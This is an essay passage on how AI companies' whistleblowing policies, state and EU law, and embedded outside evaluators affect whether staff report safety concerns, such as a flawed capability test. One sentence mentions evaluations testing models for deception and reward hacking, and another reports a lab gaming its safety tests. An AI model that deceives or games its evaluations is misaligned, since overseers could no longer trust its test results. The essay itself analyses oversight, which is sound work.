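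These differences may not be deliberate. The survey made companies choose from fixed options, and whoever filled it in may have picked the closest one. Staff still have more reason to rely on the policy than on the survey answer, because a manager or a court would consult the policy.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's public policy covers suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern the officer's own behaviour. Kaplan is a cofounder, so a report would reach someone with influence over a launch, though he may not have the authority to stop one. An employee who thinks the framework is being applied badly would also be complaining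 to the person in charge of it.

In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the policy and added a way to ask informally about a possible breach. The informal option suits the engineer well because she has a doubt about a test and isn't accusing anyone. A separate, unpublished internal policy covers breaches of the law and of other company rules.

Because the public policy is tied to the framework, the reporting channel can only enforce promises that the framework contains, and the framework no longer contains the promise to pause.

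The only Google DeepMind reporting policy that outsiders can read is Google's general code of conduct, which lists channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google said it also had several internal whistleblowing policies, and it reported no changes in 2026. The institute's 2026 index found it unclear which body inside the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement, so a Google engineer cannot easily tell whom she would need to convince.

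Meta has a complaints policy that only its own personnel can read in full, and is writing a separate procedure for AI risks. Reports under that procedure would go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They could presumably delay a model's release, which should raise p, but the Chief AI Officer also has a strong incentive to release it. According to the institute, Meta has also undermined trust in its written policies by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

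xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a non-public policy, which applied only to its own employees. It gave a few more details later that year but did not answer the 2026 survey. xAI has said its employees are protected if they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That would not obviously include a flawed test.

The 2026 index scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of its reporting policy. Anthropic came first overall. The table shows the seven features closest to perceived efficacy, along with their average, which is not part of the index.

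| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person receives reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate channel for reports about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigators with expertise and resources | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
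| Regular measurement of outcomes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of these seven | 2.1 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Index's overall score | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Anthropic and Meta score much lower on these seven features than they do overall, because they earned most of their points for reporting channels, protection from retaliation and coverage of AI risks. OpenAI scores highest on the seven features, but only because it got points for two deadlines that don't apply to safety concerns. If both deadlines were scored zero, its average would fall to 2.6.

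Individual scores may be unreliable. The institute gave OpenAI a zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. It also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for reports about executives, which AIWI listed as missing. Where the institute had no information about a feature, it scored that feature zero, so Google and Meta may have better procedures than their scores suggest. But if employees can't find a deadline in their company's policy either, the policy gives them no reason to expect one.

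### No lab publishes its results

Every company in the index scored zero for measuring outcomes. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that publish annual whistleblowing figures, so disclosure is workable. Anthropic has gone slightly further than its rivals by promising to monitor how its policy works and informally sharing some figures during a review by the evaluator METR. AIWI has asked it to publish such figures regularly.

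Staff might learn very little from totals alone. If a lab received three safety reports in a year and acted on one, its underlying rate of acting on reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Publishing such small numbers could also help colleagues guess who had reported what. Short accounts without identifying details would probably be more useful. A lab could report, for example, that an employee questioned a test, the testing team reran it and the launch moved by eight days. The lab would have to include concerns it rejected, or staff would reasonably suspect it of choosing its best cases.

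### What the law adds

California's SB 53 fills some of the gaps in the policies. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the law requires a large developer to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer must then send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken in response. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, contains the same duty.

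According to AIWI, SB 53 also requires the company to report on whistleblowing to its officers and directors every quarter and to notify employees of their rights every year. AIWI found no explicit commitment in OpenAI's policy to the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or the annual notice. OpenAI may well do all of this anyway, and the legal duty applies whatever the policy says. But staff who read only the policy won't know to expect it.

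The monthly update may be the most valuable part for perceived efficacy, because it shows an employee whether her report had any effect. The company will also find it awkward to report every month that it has taken no action. The quarterly report helps when a middle manager keeps a warning to himself.

Neither the updates to the engineer nor the quarterly briefings to directors are fast enough for her. Her first update could arrive three weeks after the launch. If staff report concerns evenly through the year, only about one in 13 reports will come in the last week of a quarter, shortly before directors hear of them. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to delay a release while they look into a concern.

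The channel is also only for covered employees, meaning staff with responsibility for safety risks, so it may exclude some of the engineer's colleagues. OpenAI's policy does not limit who may use its anonymous line, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company treats all its employees as covered. The engineer faces a different obstacle, because she has found only a reason to doubt a test and may struggle to call that a specific and substantial danger. She would have a stronger case if the lab's published framework promised a working test and the lab had not run one.

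The EU's Whistleblowing Directive goes further on feedback. Organisations with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of that, tell the reporter what they have done or plan to do, and why. The reasons matter because the engineer's estimate of p would be very different after "We checked 50 of the answers and the score did not change" than after "The review has concluded". The directive covers breaches of EU law rather than safety worries in general, and from August 2026 this includes breaches of the EU's AI Act. An engineer in Europe might argue that a broken test violates the act's duty to evaluate the most capable models properly.

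According to OpenAI's appendix, EU law may protect an employee who goes public after reporting a concern and seeing no appropriate action in the time allowed. This gives a company a reason to answer even an employee it would prefer to ignore. In 2025 AIWI wrote that several labs' policies probably violated the EU's whistleblower directive, but it did not publish its reasons or name the labs.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to cover safety concerns that existing statutes leave out, especially outside California, but Congress had not passed it as of AIWI's January 2026 review. Existing federal law even gives some employees a reason to avoid internal channels. The Dodd-Frank Act rewards people who take tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and protects them from retaliation, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it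 does not protect people who report only inside their company.

The National Whistleblower Center, a US group that advises whistleblowers, generally tells insiders to avoid internal channels, particularly those run by company lawyers. AIWI cites figures that seem to support this. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but people who had done so made up 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures applied to the same 100 people and 20 of them suffered retaliation, those 20 would include 19 of the 75 who first reported internally (25%) and one of the other 25 (4%). The two figures describe different groups, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. Some of the gap may also exist because employers can't easily punish whistleblowers they haven't identified.

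If staff follow this advice, managers will hear about fewer problems while those problems are still easy to fix. The engineer would report a length limit to a regulator, even though her own testing team could remove it in a morning.

### Could staff turn to the embedded evaluators?

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff have desks, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI followed a month later, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first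 phase of embedded assessments*.

Both companies brought these evaluators in to assess models and safeguards, not to collect complaints, but staff may still be able to raise concerns with them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can "speak directly to employees", follow the decisions behind a release and report incidents. Telling an evaluator about the cut-off answers would count as voice, since the evaluator can raise the matter with senior staff or mention it in a published report.

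An evaluator could increase p in ways that a compliance officer can't. METR's staff test models as their job, so the engineer wouldn't need to explain why a truncated answer matters. They have no launch date to meet and no manager at the lab. They might also start the conversation themselves. If evaluators routinely asked everyone who had worked on a test what was wrong with it, an employee who expected nothing to change might answer even though she would never have filed a report, and her manager couldn't tell that she had raised a concern just because she had met with an evaluator.

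How much this helps depends on what the evaluators are there to examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to review the company's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. A broken test of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon might be outside that brief, and a flaw that appears after the six weeks would come too late. Evaluators also can't order a company to delay a launch, and they may be able to publish their findings only afterwards.

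NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's scheme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the pilot did not meet Sam Altman's pledge of access equal to an employee's. An evaluator with narrow access could hear about the flawed test but be unable to inspect the logs.

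OpenAI staff may also worry about what they are allowed to say, given the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal and his contacts with METR. Whoever is right, his colleagues might want a written rule on what they may tell an evaluator. Without one, raising a concern with evaluators could be more likely to have an effect but riskier for the person who raises it.

Financial ties may affect how far staff trust independent evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but it and its partner Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. An employee might reasonably wonder how hard an evaluator would press an unwelcome finding against a company that pays for the work or has invested alongside the evaluator.

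### What insiders have said

There is little direct testimony from staff. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) reported that many current and former employees of frontier labs did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system, and that they suspected reports would be ineffective or would make their working lives harder. AIWI gave no numbers and did not explain how it chose the people it spoke to. It campaigns for better whistleblower protection, so worried employees are more likely than contented ones to contact it.

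The evidence that staff expect reports to achieve nothing is AIWI's own summary. Neither of the two insiders it quoted described futility. One said that they were not well informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". The other feared subtle, indirect consequences from using official channels, rather than dismissal.

Staff not knowing about the policy is the easiest of these problems to fix. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year as an example of a healthy approach to risk, and SB 53 now requires a yearly notice. AIWI gathered its testimony before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own, so staff may be better informed today, though not necessarily more trusting. AIWI had an "okay" impression of the reporting system at one of the labs, which it did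 not name.

Some staff have taken their concerns to outsiders without going public. Gladstone AI, which the US State Department commissioned to study AI risks, spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. TIME's 2024 article *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* quotes Gladstone's chief executive describing the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their labs would avoid catastrophe. Some worried about weak security or poor containment of future systems. One person with direct knowledge of a lab said it was gaming its safety tests. The engineer's problem is similar, though she suspects a mistake rather than deliberate gaming.

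Many of these people feared they would lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle in public. That fear only makes sense if they thought they had some influence. They may have expected little from raising their present concern and more from taking part in later decisions. That would be only partial futility, and it resembles what Milliken and colleagues suggested about employees who keep quiet to protect their credibility. But Gladstone's report doesn't establish how many staff felt this way, or how many had already told their managers.

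AIWI has designed a broader survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover barriers to speaking up, awareness of reporting channels and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI was still recruiting in June 2026, and there is no known representative survey of staff at frontier labs.

AIWI's survey is unlikely to be representative either, because employees choose whether to take part. Those who think speaking up is useless may be less likely to respond, and those with a grievance may be more likely to. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies. This protects people who might otherwise be afraid to answer, but it also means the results may not show whether staff at a lab with a detailed policy are more likely to expect a response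 than staff at a lab without one.

### Would visible follow-up bring more reports, or worse ones?

If staff stay silent because they never see a result, telling them what happened to earlier reports should encourage more of them to raise concerns. No known experiment at an AI lab has tested this. AIWI points to evidence that well-structured reporting systems reduce misconduct and catch risks early. However, companies with good systems may also have better managers, and a fall in misconduct would not show that feedback had led anyone to report. The helplessness experiments give some indirect support, since real successes helped people recover, but the participants' jobs were not at stake.

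Encouraging staff to report concerns may bring in weak or mistaken reports. OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes a safety concern needs more attention, even if they turn out to be wrong, and withholds protection only from people who knowingly say something false or misleading. It also warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. A stricter standard would reduce mistaken reports, but it would also deter the engineer, who can't prove that the length limit changed the score until somebody reruns the test.

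More reports can be worth having even if a smaller share of them are right. Suppose staff at a lab send 20 safety reports a year, of which ten identify a real fault. The lab starts explaining its decisions, and the next year it receives 60 reports, of which 18 identify a real fault. The share that are right drops from 50% to 30%, but the lab has the chance to fix eight more faults. If each report takes two days to check, the 40 extra reports take 80 days, or ten days for each extra fault.

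Promising feedback only works if the lab has enough people to check the reports. If reviewers can handle 30 reports a year and pick them at random, they will find about nine faults, fewer than before. Half of the reporters will also hear nothing despite the promise, and will learn that reporting doesn't work.

A quick first check would let reviewers look into more concerns in the same amount of time. Before anyone orders a ten-day rerun of the capability test, a reviewer could let the model finish 50 of the cut-off answers and ask the graders to mark them again. If hardly any marks change, the engineer's concern was probably mistaken, and the reviewer can show her the results so she knows someone looked into it.
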